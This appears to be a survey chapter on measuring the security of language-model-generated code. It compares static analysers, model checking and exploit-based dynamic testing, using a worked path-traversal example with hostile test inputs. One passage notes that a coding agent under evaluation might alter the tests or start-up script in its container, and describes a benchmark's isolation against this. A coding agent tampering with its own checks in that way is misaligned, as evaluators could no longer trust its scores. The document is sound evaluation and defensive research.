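# Static analysis, dynamic analysis and code-complexity metrics as measures of the security of generated code

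## What is measured when generated code is scored for security

Security scoring of generated code means deciding, usually automatically, whether code written by a language model is secure. Language models can write functions, scripts and whole applications on request, and some of that code contains errors that an attacker can exploit. Nobody has time to read all of it, so developers, benchmark builders and the companies that train the models rely on scoring procedures.

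Scoring generated code for security requires a definition of "secure", which is harder to define than "correct". A sorting function is correct if it returns the sorted list, but whether a function is secure depends on the attack, who can send it input, and what its owner wanted to protect.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and threats

Most of the vocabulary comes from two public catalogues. One is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of the types of error that can make software insecure, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research corporation. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a specific instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product, which somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An older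 answer from MITRE (2009) describes a weakness as a general type of developer error, sometimes with no security relevance, that may become a vulnerability once it is in deployed software where attackers can reach it.

The second catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records individual, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. NIST (2022), the American standards institute, explains that a CVE record ties a vulnerability to particular versions of a code base. For example, SQL injection is a weakness numbered CWE-89, while an SQL injection vulnerability in one release of a web shop could receive its own CVE number. Many CVE records can therefore correspond to a single CWE entry.

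Newly generated code has no CVE record because it belongs to no released product, and it often has no known users or deployment. People who score its security therefore tend to use the CWE list. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues studied GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and held that nobody can call a flaw exploitable without a model of the attacker. They therefore checked only whether each program showed the characteristics of a CWE entry, and found that about 40% of 1,689 programs did. They called those programs vulnerable, but by MITRE's definitions they had counted weaknesses. The figure describes Copilot as it was in 2021. A replication, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), found improvement on some of the same scenarios, including the two that concern file paths.

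Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on a security policy. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as whatever allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". For example, if a maker promises that a device will erase its data after several failed logins, and a thief with physical access can bypass that protection, the device has a vulnerability. If the maker promised no such protection, numbering authorities should not count the thief's success as a vulnerability. "Secure" therefore means secure against a particular threat, and a security score is incomplete if it does not specify that threat.

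### One task, three programs

Suppose that a developer asks a model for a Python function that takes a file name from a website visitor and returns that file from the upload folder. The model might write this, version A:

```python
import os
UPLOADS = "/srv/app/uploads"

def read_upload(name):
    path = os.path.join(UPLOADS, name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

Version B, with the same first two lines, works out where the path really leads before opening anything:

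```python
def read_upload(name):
    root = os.path.realpath(UPLOADS)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([root, path]) != root:
        raise PermissionError("outside the upload folder")
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

Version C refuses every request:

```python
def read_upload(name):
    raise PermissionError("access denied")
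```

Version A does what the developer asked, and a visitor who requests `report.pdf` receives that file. But the operating system interprets `..` as "the folder above", so a visitor who requests `../../../etc/passwd` reaches outside the upload folder and receives the server's list of user accounts. This error is path traversal, number 22 in the catalogue. MITRE's *CWE-22* describes a second way to exploit it. If the requested name is an absolute path such as `/etc/passwd`, Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder and keeps only the name.

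Version B resolves the path before checking that it begins with the right folder, because the same check on the unresolved path would wrongly accept `/srv/app/uploads/../secret.txt`. For this reason, MITRE advises programmers to reduce a path to its canonical form before validating it. `realpath` produces the canonical form and also follows symbolic links (files that point to other files).

Versions A and C both have real counterparts. Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, searched GitHub for JavaScript code similar to version A, a small file server that joins a folder to whatever path the visitor sends. They confirmed by attack that 1,756 open-source projects were exploitable. The chatbots they tried reproduced the pattern even when told to write secure code. For version C, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*,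 show a case in which a technique meant to make a model's code safer left only the import lines and an empty function declaration.

Whether the three programs are secure also depends on the threat. Version B stops a visitor from reaching files outside the folder, but it doesn't stop a visitor from requesting another customer's upload by name, because it doesn't check who is asking. This is a separate weakness, missing authorization (CWE-862), which matters only if the uploads are private. For Version A, MITRE notes that the behaviour may be legitimate, or at worst a bug, if only the server's administrator can supply the name.

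In what follows the threat is path traversal by an ordinary visitor. Against that threat A is insecure, while B and C are secure.

### Oracles and their errors

In software testing, an oracle is the tool, test or reviewer that determines whether a piece of code is secure. Four families of measures can serve as the oracle.

- Static analysis examines the source code without running it, by matching patterns or by tracing how data flows through it.
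- Dynamic analysis runs the code, usually inside a container (a sealed-off environment on the host machine), and observes what it does.
- Complexity metrics count features of the code such as its length and its branches, and become an oracle only once somebody sets a threshold.
- Review gives the code to a person, or to a second language model acting as judge, for an opinion.

In dynamic analysis, a functional test checks whether the code does what the task asked, and an exploit test attacks the running code and checks for a defined harmful effect, such as exposing the contents of a file outside the folder. Version A passes the functional test but fails the exploit test, so it is correct but exploitable. Functional tests often accept such code by design. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) includes a functional test for a task much like this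 example, and it accepts both the safe and the unsafe library call for sending a file.

Every oracle makes mistakes, and they come in two kinds. The table gives invented counts for an oracle that judged 1,000 samples. "Positive" means the oracle flagged the sample as insecure.

| | Truly insecure | Truly secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 true positives | 80 false positives | 240 |
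| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 720 true negatives | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Flagging version A is a true positive, and missing it is a false negative. Flagging version B is a false positive. Version C returns nothing, so it leaks no data, and not flagging it is a true negative.

Four ratios summarise the table. Recall is the share of truly insecure samples that the oracle flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are truly insecure, 160 of 240, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of truly secure samples that the oracle flags, 80 of 800, or 10%. The base rate, which depends on the code and not on the oracle, is the share of all samples that are truly insecure, 200 of 1,000, or 20%.

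Precision depends on the base rate, as the formula shows:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If the same oracle scores 1,000 samples from a more careful model, 5% of them insecure, and its recall and false-positive rate stay the same, it flags 40 of the 50 insecure samples and 95 of the 950 secure ones. Its precision drops from 67% to 30%, so a precision figure measured on one model's output does not carry over to another's.

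The share of samples flagged can also differ from the share that are insecure. In the table, 24% are flagged and 20% are insecure. The two shares can match by chance when misses and false alarms cancel out. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared the static analyser Semgrep with human labels on 1,080 samples of generated code. Semgrep classed 60% of the samples as secure and the human reviewers classed 61% as secure, but they agreed on only 65% of individual samples.

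The ground truth in such a comparison also depends on how it was produced. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, one reviewer read all the samples and a second independently read 108 of them. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was high (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). They checked each sample only for the one CWE entry that its task was designed to provoke. Code they labelled secure may therefore contain other weaknesses, just as version B would count as secure under CWE-22 even though it serves other people's files.

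### From verdicts to a score

To score a model, evaluators collect verdicts on many samples and average them. The usual template comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who measured only whether code worked. Their pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples for a problem passes all its unit tests (small functional tests). Drawing exactly k samples gives a noisy estimate, so they drew a larger number n, counted the c samples that passed, and computed

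pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n all fail. For k = 1 the formula shrinks to c ÷ n, the plain share of samples that pass.

Fu and colleagues adapted the formula to security by counting a sample as successful only if it passes all the unit tests and the security oracle finds no vulnerability in it. With k = 1, this gives the secure-pass rate, the share of outputs that meet both conditions.

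Suppose a model answers the upload task ten times, producing version A five times, version B three times and version C twice, and the oracle makes no mistakes.

| What counts as success | Samples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Works (pass@1) | A and B: 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Secure, working or not | B and C: 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Works and is secure (secure-pass rate) | B: 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Secure, among those that work | B: 3 of 8 | 37.5% |

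All four numbers come from the same ten programs. An older measure, which Fu and colleagues label SVEN-SR after the system that used it, gives a fifth. It removes duplicates and programs that do not compile, then calculates the percentage of the remaining programs that are secure. Here, one copy each of A, B and C remains, and two of the three are secure, so the score is 67%.

The choice of k matters just as much. At k = 5 the same ten samples score 1 − 21 ÷ 252, or about 92%, because five draws will probably include at least one copy of B. The 92% applies to a developer who can tell which of the five is B, while the 30% at k = 1 applies to one who accepts the first suggestion. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) emphasizes k = 1 largely for this reason.

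Published results are easy to miscompare because papers sometimes use nearly the same name for different metrics. The third row of the table is called SecurePass@1 in *SEEK* (2026), sec-pass@k in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) and Func-Sec@k in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026). Those variations are harmless, but *Toward Secure Code Generation* uses the name Secure-Pass@1 for the second row, which measures security regardless of whether the code works. The ten samples above would score 50% on the second row's metric and 30% on the third's.

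Papers can also use the same formula with different oracles for judging whether code is secure. *Task Vectors* uses the static analyser CodeQL, and *Self-Evaluation* uses security tests. *RealSec-bench* (2026) runs a static tool, then uses a panel of language models to filter false alarms out of its reports. Two of these papers could therefore both report a secure-pass rate of 40% for code that is not equally secure.

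### Three uses of a score

People ask for security scores for different purposes, and an oracle that serves one may do badly at another.

In everyday use, a developer or an automatic gate in front of a code repository has to accept or reject a single function. Averages are little help here because this particular verdict has to be right. A false negative puts the vulnerable version A on the server, and a false positive leads someone to try to repair version B, which has nothing wrong with it.

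Benchmarks compare models by running them on the same tasks and ranking them by their secure-pass rates. Mistakes in judging single samples matter less here if they fall about evenly on all the models, but an oracle that misses the errors typical of one model will score that model too high.

Supplying a training signal means feeding the oracle's verdict back into the process that produces the code. A trainer may reward a model for output that the oracle passes. Feedback can also change the code without changing the model. PromSec, one of the techniques that Dai and colleagues examined, scans the generated code, revises it, derives a new prompt from the revision and repeats until the scanner reports nothing. In both cases the code changes in response to the oracle, so the oracle's error rates, measured beforehand on ordinary code, may no longer hold. An oracle that checks only for leaked files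 gives versions B and C the same mark, so training on that mark alone does not favor the one that works.

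## The case for static analysis

Static analysers differ mainly in how much of a program they model. The simplest ones check one expression at a time. Others follow a value from where it enters the program to where it could do harm, and a few translate the whole program into a logical formula. Researchers have scored generated code with all three kinds, and the three versions of the upload function show what the deeper analysis adds.

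### Rules on the syntax tree

Bandit is a free tool that looks for common security problems in Python code. It parses each file into an abstract syntax tree, in which every call, assignment and string is a node, and runs small programs called plugins to check those nodes. One plugin looks for web requests that switch off certificate checking. For the line `requests.get('https://gmail.com', verify=False)`, the tree contains a call, the function's name and an argument `verify` with the value `False`, and the plugin can detect the problem from these alone. A sample report in OpenStack's *bandit.plugins package*, an old edition of the tool's documentation, rates this finding High for both severity and confidence and gives the file and line of the call.

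Another old page, OpenStack's *Bandit Test Plugins*, sorts the plugins into groups such as dangerous calls, dangerous imports, cryptography and injection. No group deals with file paths, so a scan with these plugins should report nothing on version A, B or C. A new plugin could not easily fill the gap, because the harmful call in version A, `open(path, "rb")`, also appears in version B, where a check two lines earlier makes it safe.

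### Patterns

Semgrep compares code with patterns that themselves look like code. In a pattern, `...` stands for any code at all, and a name such as `$X` stands for any identifier. Semgrep's *python.flask.security.secure-static-file-serve.avoid_send_file_without_path_sanitization* is a public rule for Flask, a Python web framework. It matches a call to `flask.send_file(filename, ...)` inside any function that answers web requests and has a parameter named `filename`. Written as such a function, version A becomes:

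```python
@app.route("/files/<path:filename>")
def download(filename):
    filename = os.path.join(UPLOADS, filename)
    return flask.send_file(filename)
```

The rule matches this code, which is a true positive. If a programmer adds version B's check before the last line, the rule still matches because it has no condition about checks. That match is a false positive. Version C never calls `send_file`, so the rule produces no finding.

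Variable names also affect whether the rule matches. If the model had stored the joined path under the name `path` and sent `path`, the rule would have matched neither A nor B. Two models that write equally dangerous code could therefore get different scores because they name their variables differently.

### Taint analysis

To tell A from B, a tool has to follow the data through the program. Semgrep does this with a separate kind of rule, taint analysis, which tracks untrusted data from a source (where it enters) to a sink (a sensitive operation). Assignments and function calls carry the taint, and a sanitising step, which transforms or checks the data, removes it. The analysis reports a finding when tainted data reaches a sink. Semgrep's documentation describes this tracking within the body of a single function.

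GitHub's CodeQL can track data across functions. As Rydén, Schiller and colleagues (2024), in *LLMSecCode*, explain, the tool first turns the source files into a relational database, and analysts then run queries against it. A taint query selects every route through the program that leads from a source to a sink without a sanitising step. Suppose that a web handler calls version A:

```python
@app.route("/file")
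def serve():
    return read_upload(request.args.get("name"))
```

The source is `request.args.get("name")`, which returns whatever the visitor typed. That value goes into `read_upload`, `os.path.join` uses it to build `path`, and `open(path, "rb")` is the sink. Nothing checks the value between the source and the sink, so the query reports the flow.

GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* documents the CodeQL query for this weakness with three small programs. One, labelled BAD, joins a folder to the visitor's file name, as version A does. Another, labelled GOOD, normalises the path and then uses `startswith` to check that it begins with the permitted folder. Version B also normalises the path before checking it, but it uses `commonpath` for the check, so the query will flag version B unless its list of sanitising checks includes that function. The query reports nothing for version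 C because the file name never reaches a sink.

That list of accepted checks can contain mistakes. GitHub's GOOD example tests for the prefix `/server/static/images` with no slash at the end, so a path into a neighbouring folder named `/server/static/images-private` would also pass. A query that treats this test as a sanitising step will miss the flaw in every program that uses the test.

The query also needs a source. Without the web handler, version A is a function with a parameter called `name`, and nothing in the code shows that the value comes from an untrusted user. A taint query that starts from web requests would find no path. Benchmark builders can avoid this by including the web handler in the task.

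The table gives the verdicts that follow from the rules' definitions, with path traversal by a visitor as the threat.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Insecure | Secure | Secure |
| Bandit's plugins | No finding | No finding | No finding |
| Semgrep's pattern rule, on Flask versions that keep the name `filename` | Finding | Finding | No finding |
| CodeQL's taint query, with the web handler | Finding | No finding if the query recognises `commonpath` | No finding |

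### Bounded model checking

Taint analysis shows that a dangerous path exists in the code, but it doesn't produce an input that causes the harm. Bounded model checking can produce such an input for certain kinds of error. It is a form of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, but like the other techniques here it works on the source without running it.

The checker treats a program as a sequence of states. A state consists of the current position in the code and the value of every variable. Let I(s₀) mean that s₀ is a legitimate starting state, T(s, s′) that the program can move from s to s′ in one step, and φ(s) that nothing has gone wrong in s. The checker then builds the formula

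I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds such values, they spell out a run of at most k steps that ends in an error. This run is the counterexample. If no such values exist, the program cannot commit that error within k steps.

*How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a C program that GPT-4 wrote to add two numbers. The largest value an `int` in C can hold is usually 2,147,483,647. If a user enters that number and 1, the sum wraps round to −2,147,483,648, so those two inputs are a counterexample to the claim that the addition is safe. The overflow remained when the researchers asked GPT-4 for a version without security vulnerabilities.

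They applied the same method to C programs written by nine models. Each prompt combined one of 200 kinds of program with one of 100 styles, and 331,000 of the resulting programs compiled. After removing near-duplicates, they ran a model checker called ESBMC on the remaining 310,531 programs for up to 500 seconds each. ESBMC found a counterexample in 62.07% of them and completed the verification without finding an error in 8.27%. It ran out of time on 26.99% and failed with an internal error on 2.67%.

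An earlier edition of the study stopped after one pass through each loop and found 51.24% of GPT-3.5-turbo's programs vulnerable. The later edition unrolls loops until it finds an error, completes the proof or runs out of time, and it found 65.07% of that model's programs vulnerable. The two sets of programs are not identical, but the deeper search probably accounts for much of the difference.

A counterexample is stronger evidence than a matched pattern, but it still depends on how the checker defines an error. Overflows on `scanf`, the C function that reads input, make up 28% of the violations in the study, and null pointers account for another 38%. These are weaknesses, but not necessarily vulnerabilities. ESBMC reports two `scanf` overflows in the addition program, yet the printed code uses the function to read one integer into one integer variable, and it is hard to see which buffer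 could overflow.

The method also covers only what its users can express as a formula. Tihanyi and colleagues exclude SQL injection and cross-site scripting because nobody has a general mathematical model of how a database or a browser interprets text. Path traversal isn't on their list of detectable errors either, so a C translation of version A could pass verification and still expose the server's password file.

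### From findings to a score

Anyone who scans generated code has to decide which findings make a program count as insecure. The simplest rule is to count any finding, while a narrower one is to count only findings of the CWE entry that the task was meant to provoke. Pearce and colleagues configured CodeQL in the narrower way, although they noted that many of their programs had other flaws. A login function, for instance, might allow SQL injection and also protect passwords poorly, but only the flaw that the task was meant to provoke would affect the verdict.

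*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), by contrast, examined code that developers had already put into public projects. There was therefore no target weakness, and the study checked for every CWE entry it could. The shares of code found insecure in the two studies are not comparable.

Severity thresholds also change the count, and a stricter threshold makes the same code look safer. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) kept only Semgrep findings rated ERROR or WARNING and Bandit findings rated medium or higher for both severity and confidence.

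Using a smaller set of rules also affects which flaws are found. GitHub includes CodeQL's path-traversal query for Python in the suite for code scanning. It rates the C and C++ query, *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, as less precise and includes it only in two broader suites. An evaluator who loads just the code-scanning suites would therefore penalise path traversal in Python but overlook it in C. Access can matter too, since Semgrep shows the definition of one of its path-traversal rules only to logged-in users. Because public rules can change, Lunghi and colleagues froze a copy of a 225-rule set.

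Evaluators who run several tools need a way to combine the results. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a study that marked a program as vulnerable if CodeQL, Bandit or a human reviewer flagged it. This catches more flaws than any one of the three would alone, but it also includes all their false alarms.

The last choice is which programs to count in the denominator. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same denominator as SVEN-SR, which leaves out duplicates and programs that don't compile. With a model checker, the evaluator also has to decide how to treat timeouts. Tihanyi and colleagues divide the failures by all programs, which makes Gemma-7B the worst of the nine models at 67% and puts GPT-4o-mini at 57%. But ESBMC timed out on 37% of GPT-4o-mini's programs and 16% of Gemma-7B's. Counting only the programs that either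 passed or failed reverses the order of the two models, with 93% of GPT-4o-mini's programs vulnerable and 85% of Gemma-7B's.

### Pearce and colleagues and the CodeQL tradition

Much of this practice goes back to Pearce and colleagues' 2021 study of Copilot. Its central experiment used 54 unfinished programs, three for each of 18 weaknesses from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. They asked Copilot for 25 completions of each program and discarded duplicates and any that did not parse or compile. Of the 1,084 programs left, 44% contained the target weakness. The better-known figure of about 40% also includes two other experiments, one that varied the wording of a single prompt and one on hardware designs.

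They chose CodeQL because it covered more kinds of weakness than other tools, and remarked that it "seems fair to use one GitHub tool to test the other". The lead author's conference slides, *In Need of 'Pair' Review* (Pearce, 2022), give a further reason: "Manual analysis does not scale!" CodeQL scored only 40 of the 54 scenarios, however. They scored the other 14 by hand, including all the scenarios on missing authentication, dangerous file uploads and poorly protected passwords, where the verdict depends on what the application is for.

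Copilot's results on path traversal were among its worst. When asked for C code to open a user-named file from a safe folder, it produced 17 vulnerable programs out of 18. Five of its 23 Python web handlers for serving images were vulnerable, as were all 7 of its programs for unpacking an archive.

"Asleep at the Keyboard?" counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely was. If Copilot built an SQL query unsafely but stopped before sending it to the database, the program counted as safe. The study also assumed that any function Copilot called but did not define was safe, and it did not check whether the code worked correctly. These rules probably lowered the number of vulnerable programs it found, and they meant that an unfinished or useless answer could pass as secure.

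Newer versions of Copilot did better in the 2023 replication, though *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, notes that they still produced insecure code. The earlier results have dated, but the experimental design is still in use. Five years later, Sun and colleagues also give models prompts built around CWE entries, take 25 completions of each, and score them with CodeQL.

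### Meta's own detector

In December 2023 Meta published *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with a purpose-built analyser called the Insecure Code Detector. The detector has 189 rules for 50 CWE entries in eight programming languages. Some rules are Semgrep patterns, some use weggli (a similar pattern language for C and C++), and the rest are regular expressions, which match plain text. Meta designed the detector to work even on incomplete code that no parser accepts, since models sometimes produce it.

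Bhatt and colleagues also used the same detector to create the test. They ran it over a large body of open-source code and collected the places where a rule matched. For one kind of task, they gave the model being tested the ten lines before the match and asked it to continue. For the other, they used a language model to turn the surrounding code into a written instruction. They then ran the detector on the answers and scored each model by the share of answers with no findings.

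The detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% when checked against 50 hand-labelled answers per language. On average, the seven models in the study gave insecure code in 30% of the test cases. If the detector's precision and recall hold for the whole test, the true share is about 36% (30% × 0.96 ÷ 0.79).

The recall figure probably overstates how well the detector works as a general tool. Every task came from code that one of the detector's rules already matched, so the test over-represents the kinds of insecure code that the rules describe. Recall can be much lower on tasks from other sources. Firouzi and Ghafari, for example, measured 34% for CodeQL.

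Bhatt and colleagues also found that models that were better at coding tended to give more insecure answers. They measured coding quality by textual similarity to the original code, in which the detector had found a flaw. A model that reproduces the original closely will score well on quality and badly on security, so the correlation may come partly from the test's design.

Rydén and colleagues later incorporated CyberSecEval into LLMSecCode, a framework that also tests how well models write and repair programs. They built it partly so that researchers could test open models on their own machines. Of the nine models they tested, DeepSeek Coder 33B Instruct scored highest on writing and repairing code, but Llama 2 7B Chat scored highest on security, with no security issues found in 76.5% of its answers.

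### How common static scoring is

Firouzi and Ghafari's review shows how widely researchers have adopted static analysis. It lists nine papers on secure code generation published in leading software-engineering venues in 2025. Eight used a static analyser to evaluate the code, and the ninth relied on manual inspection alone. Of the eight, five used CodeQL and three used SonarQube, a general code-quality tool. Bandit is also common, usually alongside CodeQL. In four of the eight, no human inspected the results, and the review's table of evaluation tools includes none that runs the code and attacks it.

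The sample is small and leaves out security and machine learning conferences, so it may understate the use of exploit tests elsewhere. The three papers that used SonarQube were also concerned with general code quality. Still, within software engineering, a claim in 2025 that a technique made generated code more secure usually meant that a static analyser had reported fewer problems.

### Why its advocates prefer it

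Static analysis is practical because, as Lunghi and colleagues note, it requires neither a runtime environment nor test inputs. An evaluator can therefore score a lone function for which nobody has written a test. Their system runs Semgrep after every line a model writes, provided the unfinished code parses. This advantage shrinks as the analysis gets deeper. Pearce, Tihanyi, Sun and their colleagues all had to discard programs that did not compile.

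Advocates also value repeatability. A pattern or taint analysis returns the same findings each time it is run with the same code, tool version, rules and settings, so anyone can check a published score by rerunning it. A model checker with a time limit is a partial exception. On a trial set of 1,000 programs, ESBMC reported 336 as vulnerable with a limit of one second per program and 491 with a limit of 300 seconds, so a faster computer might also change the result.

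Static analysis can also cover code that no test reaches. Tihanyi and colleagues point out that dynamic analysis may not exercise every path. If a model writes version B but skips the check when a debugging option is on, a test with the option off will find nothing wrong, whereas a taint query also searches the unchecked branch. A completed proof goes further and covers every possible input, though only for the errors that the checker can express.

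When the analyser finds something, it reports the location. Lunghi and colleagues note that each alert identifies a line and a rule, so it is easy to pass back to a model. Their system deletes the code from the flagged line onwards, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. CodeQL shows the path data takes from source to sink, and ESBMC gives the values that trigger the error. A developer who receives only a percentage, or learns only that an attack succeeded, still has to find the cause.

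Finally, some weaknesses have no visible effect when the program runs. A request with certificate checking switched off fetches the same page as one with checking on. The difference appears only if somebody intercepts the connection and presents a false certificate, which ordinary tests do not do. Similarly, a program with a password written into its source code still logs in correctly. In one of Pearce and colleagues' scenarios, CodeQL found such credentials in 11 of 22 programs. When the prompt already contained lines that loaded the database credentials from outside the code, it found them in only 1 of 22.

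## The case for running the code

Static analysis looks for dangerous code, whereas dynamic analysis attacks the running program and looks for harm.

### One evaluation from start to finish

As an example, suppose the task for the upload function already includes the web handler that passes a visitor's `name` to `read_upload`, and the model writes only the function. The stages and time limits below come from *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks drawn from publicly recorded vulnerabilities.

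The evaluator creates a fresh container for every sample so that leftover files and processes cannot affect the next one. In the first stage, it inserts the generated code, builds the project and starts the server, with a limit of five minutes. It then runs the functional tests, followed by the exploit test, with a limit of two minutes for each.

For this task, the evaluator puts `report.pdf` in the upload folder and a file called `secret.txt`, which contains a long random string, in the folder above it. The two tests could look like this, where `REPORT` and `SECRET` hold the contents of the two files:

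```python
import requests
URL = "http://localhost:5000/file"

def works():
    reply = requests.get(URL, params={"name": "report.pdf"})
    return reply.content == REPORT

def exploited():
    for name in ["../secret.txt", "/srv/app/secret.txt"]:
        reply = requests.get(URL, params={"name": name})
        if SECRET in reply.content:
            return True
    return False
```

Version A returns the report and then returns the secret. Version B returns the report but raises an error for both hostile names. Version C raises an error for all three requests, so it fails the functional test and the result of the exploit test no longer matters.

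| | Builds and starts | Functional test | Exploit test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Yes | Pass | Secret leaks | Correct but exploitable |
| Version B | Yes | Pass | No leak | Secure |
| Version C | Yes | Fail | No leak | Incorrect |

The exploit test looks for the secret string because other signs can mislead. For example, when the check in version B works, it raises an error, and the visitor may see "500 Internal Server Error", which usually means that something has broken.

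The absence of a leak can also be misleading. If the container runs out of memory before the attack arrives, version A leaks nothing and looks secure. Yu and colleagues therefore call a program secure only if the exploit runs to completion without the harmful effect. When the infrastructure fails, they rerun the sample and record no verdict for the failed attempt.

Testing coding agents, language models that can edit files and run commands, requires a further precaution because an agent might change the tests or the start-up script in its own container. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) copies into a second container only the files the agent was allowed to edit, then rebuilds the project there with the original script and runs tests the agent has never seen.

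### What counts as harm

A leaked file is easy to recognise, but a C program that reads past the end of an array often shows no symptom, because it uses whatever value is there and carries on. Evaluators can detect such errors with a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that the compiler adds to the program. (It is unrelated to the sanitising steps of taint analysis.) AddressSanitizer, the most common one, checks memory accesses as the program runs. When an access falls outside the permitted area, it stops the program and reports the error.

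*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses this sanitizer for out-of-bounds errors. For denial of service, where an attacker tries to tie up the program, it sets a time limit and checks whether the program finishes on a hostile input. For SQL injection, it checks whether the attack altered data it should not have been able to reach.

Sometimes the hostile input is a single unusual value. One task in A.S.E 2.0 comes from libjpeg-turbo, an image library whose GIF reader once divided by zero when an image had a width of zero. The task description requires code that reads the image's dimensions but doesn't mention that they might be zero. GPT-5.4's code passed every functional test, but a zero-width GIF exploited it in every run. When the prompt happened to include the zero check from the library's reader for another image format, GPT-5.4 copied the check and the exploit failed every time.

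### Prepared exploits, fuzzers and scanners

In all these examples, somebody prepared an attack on a known weak point. Other dynamic tools search for the weak point themselves.

A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes, hangs and sanitizer reports. This works well for memory errors because a crash indicates a fault in almost any program. It works less well for path traversal, which need not cause a crash. Even if a fuzzer happened to request `../secret.txt` from version A, the server would return the file normally, and the fuzzer would report nothing unless somebody had added a check for leaked data.

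A web vulnerability scanner crawls a running site to collect its addresses and parameters, then tries a stock list of attacks on each. It would probably catch version A, since `../../../etc/passwd` is a standard entry in such lists and that file's contents are easy to recognise. But it first has to find the site's `name` parameter. It also lacks the information that one customer's uploads should be hidden from another.

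Neither tool checks whether the program does its job. Their findings also depend on how long they run and, for a fuzzer, on chance. For a benchmark, prepared exploits have the advantage that every answer to a task faces the same attack, and the evaluator can confirm beforehand that the attack works on a program known to be vulnerable. But a prepared exploit covers only the harm its writer had in mind. Cheng (2026) notes in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* that dynamic techniques can reveal only what happens in the parts of a program they execute, with the inputs they try.

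### From single functions to whole applications

CWEval has 119 tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, covering 31 CWE entries. In each task, the model receives a function's name, its inputs and outputs, and a description of what it should do. The descriptions contain no security advice, but they include the facts that make security relevant, such as that a web address comes from a user.

Peng and colleagues wrote functional and security tests for each task, along with at least two working reference solutions, including one that is secure and one that fails the security tests. These solutions show that a programmer could meet the task's functional requirements with or without introducing the vulnerability. To cover more programming languages, the researchers had language models translate the tasks and then corrected the translations by hand.

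Their main metric, func-sec@k, is the secure-pass rate when k is 1. GPT-4o did best among the 2024 models they tested. 81% of its answers worked, and 50% both worked and were secure. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, the figures were 53% and 27%. The difference between the two figures is the share of answers that work but are exploitable, about 31% for GPT-4o.

Newer models do better on the same tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) compared 32 models from seven families, using 100 answers per task from each model. Among the newest flagships in the study, the share of correct but exploitable answers ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

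Google's results show why it helps to report more than one number. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working code 69% of the time and working, secure code 38% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 94% and about 66%. The newer model writes working, secure code much more often, but about 28% of its answers still work and are insecure, compared with 31% for the older model. This share has changed little because some of the code that used to fail now works but is insecure.

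Some weaknesses hardly improved. For nearly every model, most working answers still allowed log injection, in which an attacker forges an extra log entry by adding a line break to a message. The OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships improved strongly on path traversal, but for each of the other newest models, at least half of the working answers were exploitable.

Peng and colleagues published the tasks and their secure solutions in January 2025. Later models may have seen them in training, which may explain part of the overall gain.

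BaxBench, another benchmark from 2025, tests whole web back ends, the parts of applications that run on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 web frameworks in six programming languages. The model receives a description of the requests that the application must handle and writes the complete program. Security experts wrote the exploits, which are hostile requests sent to the running application. The exploits do not depend on the source code, so the same one can test a Python application and a Rust one.

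On BaxBench, OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, produced a working application in 62% of attempts. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that the exploits succeeded against around half of the applications that passed the functional tests. The benchmark's metric, sec_pass@1, is also a secure-pass rate.

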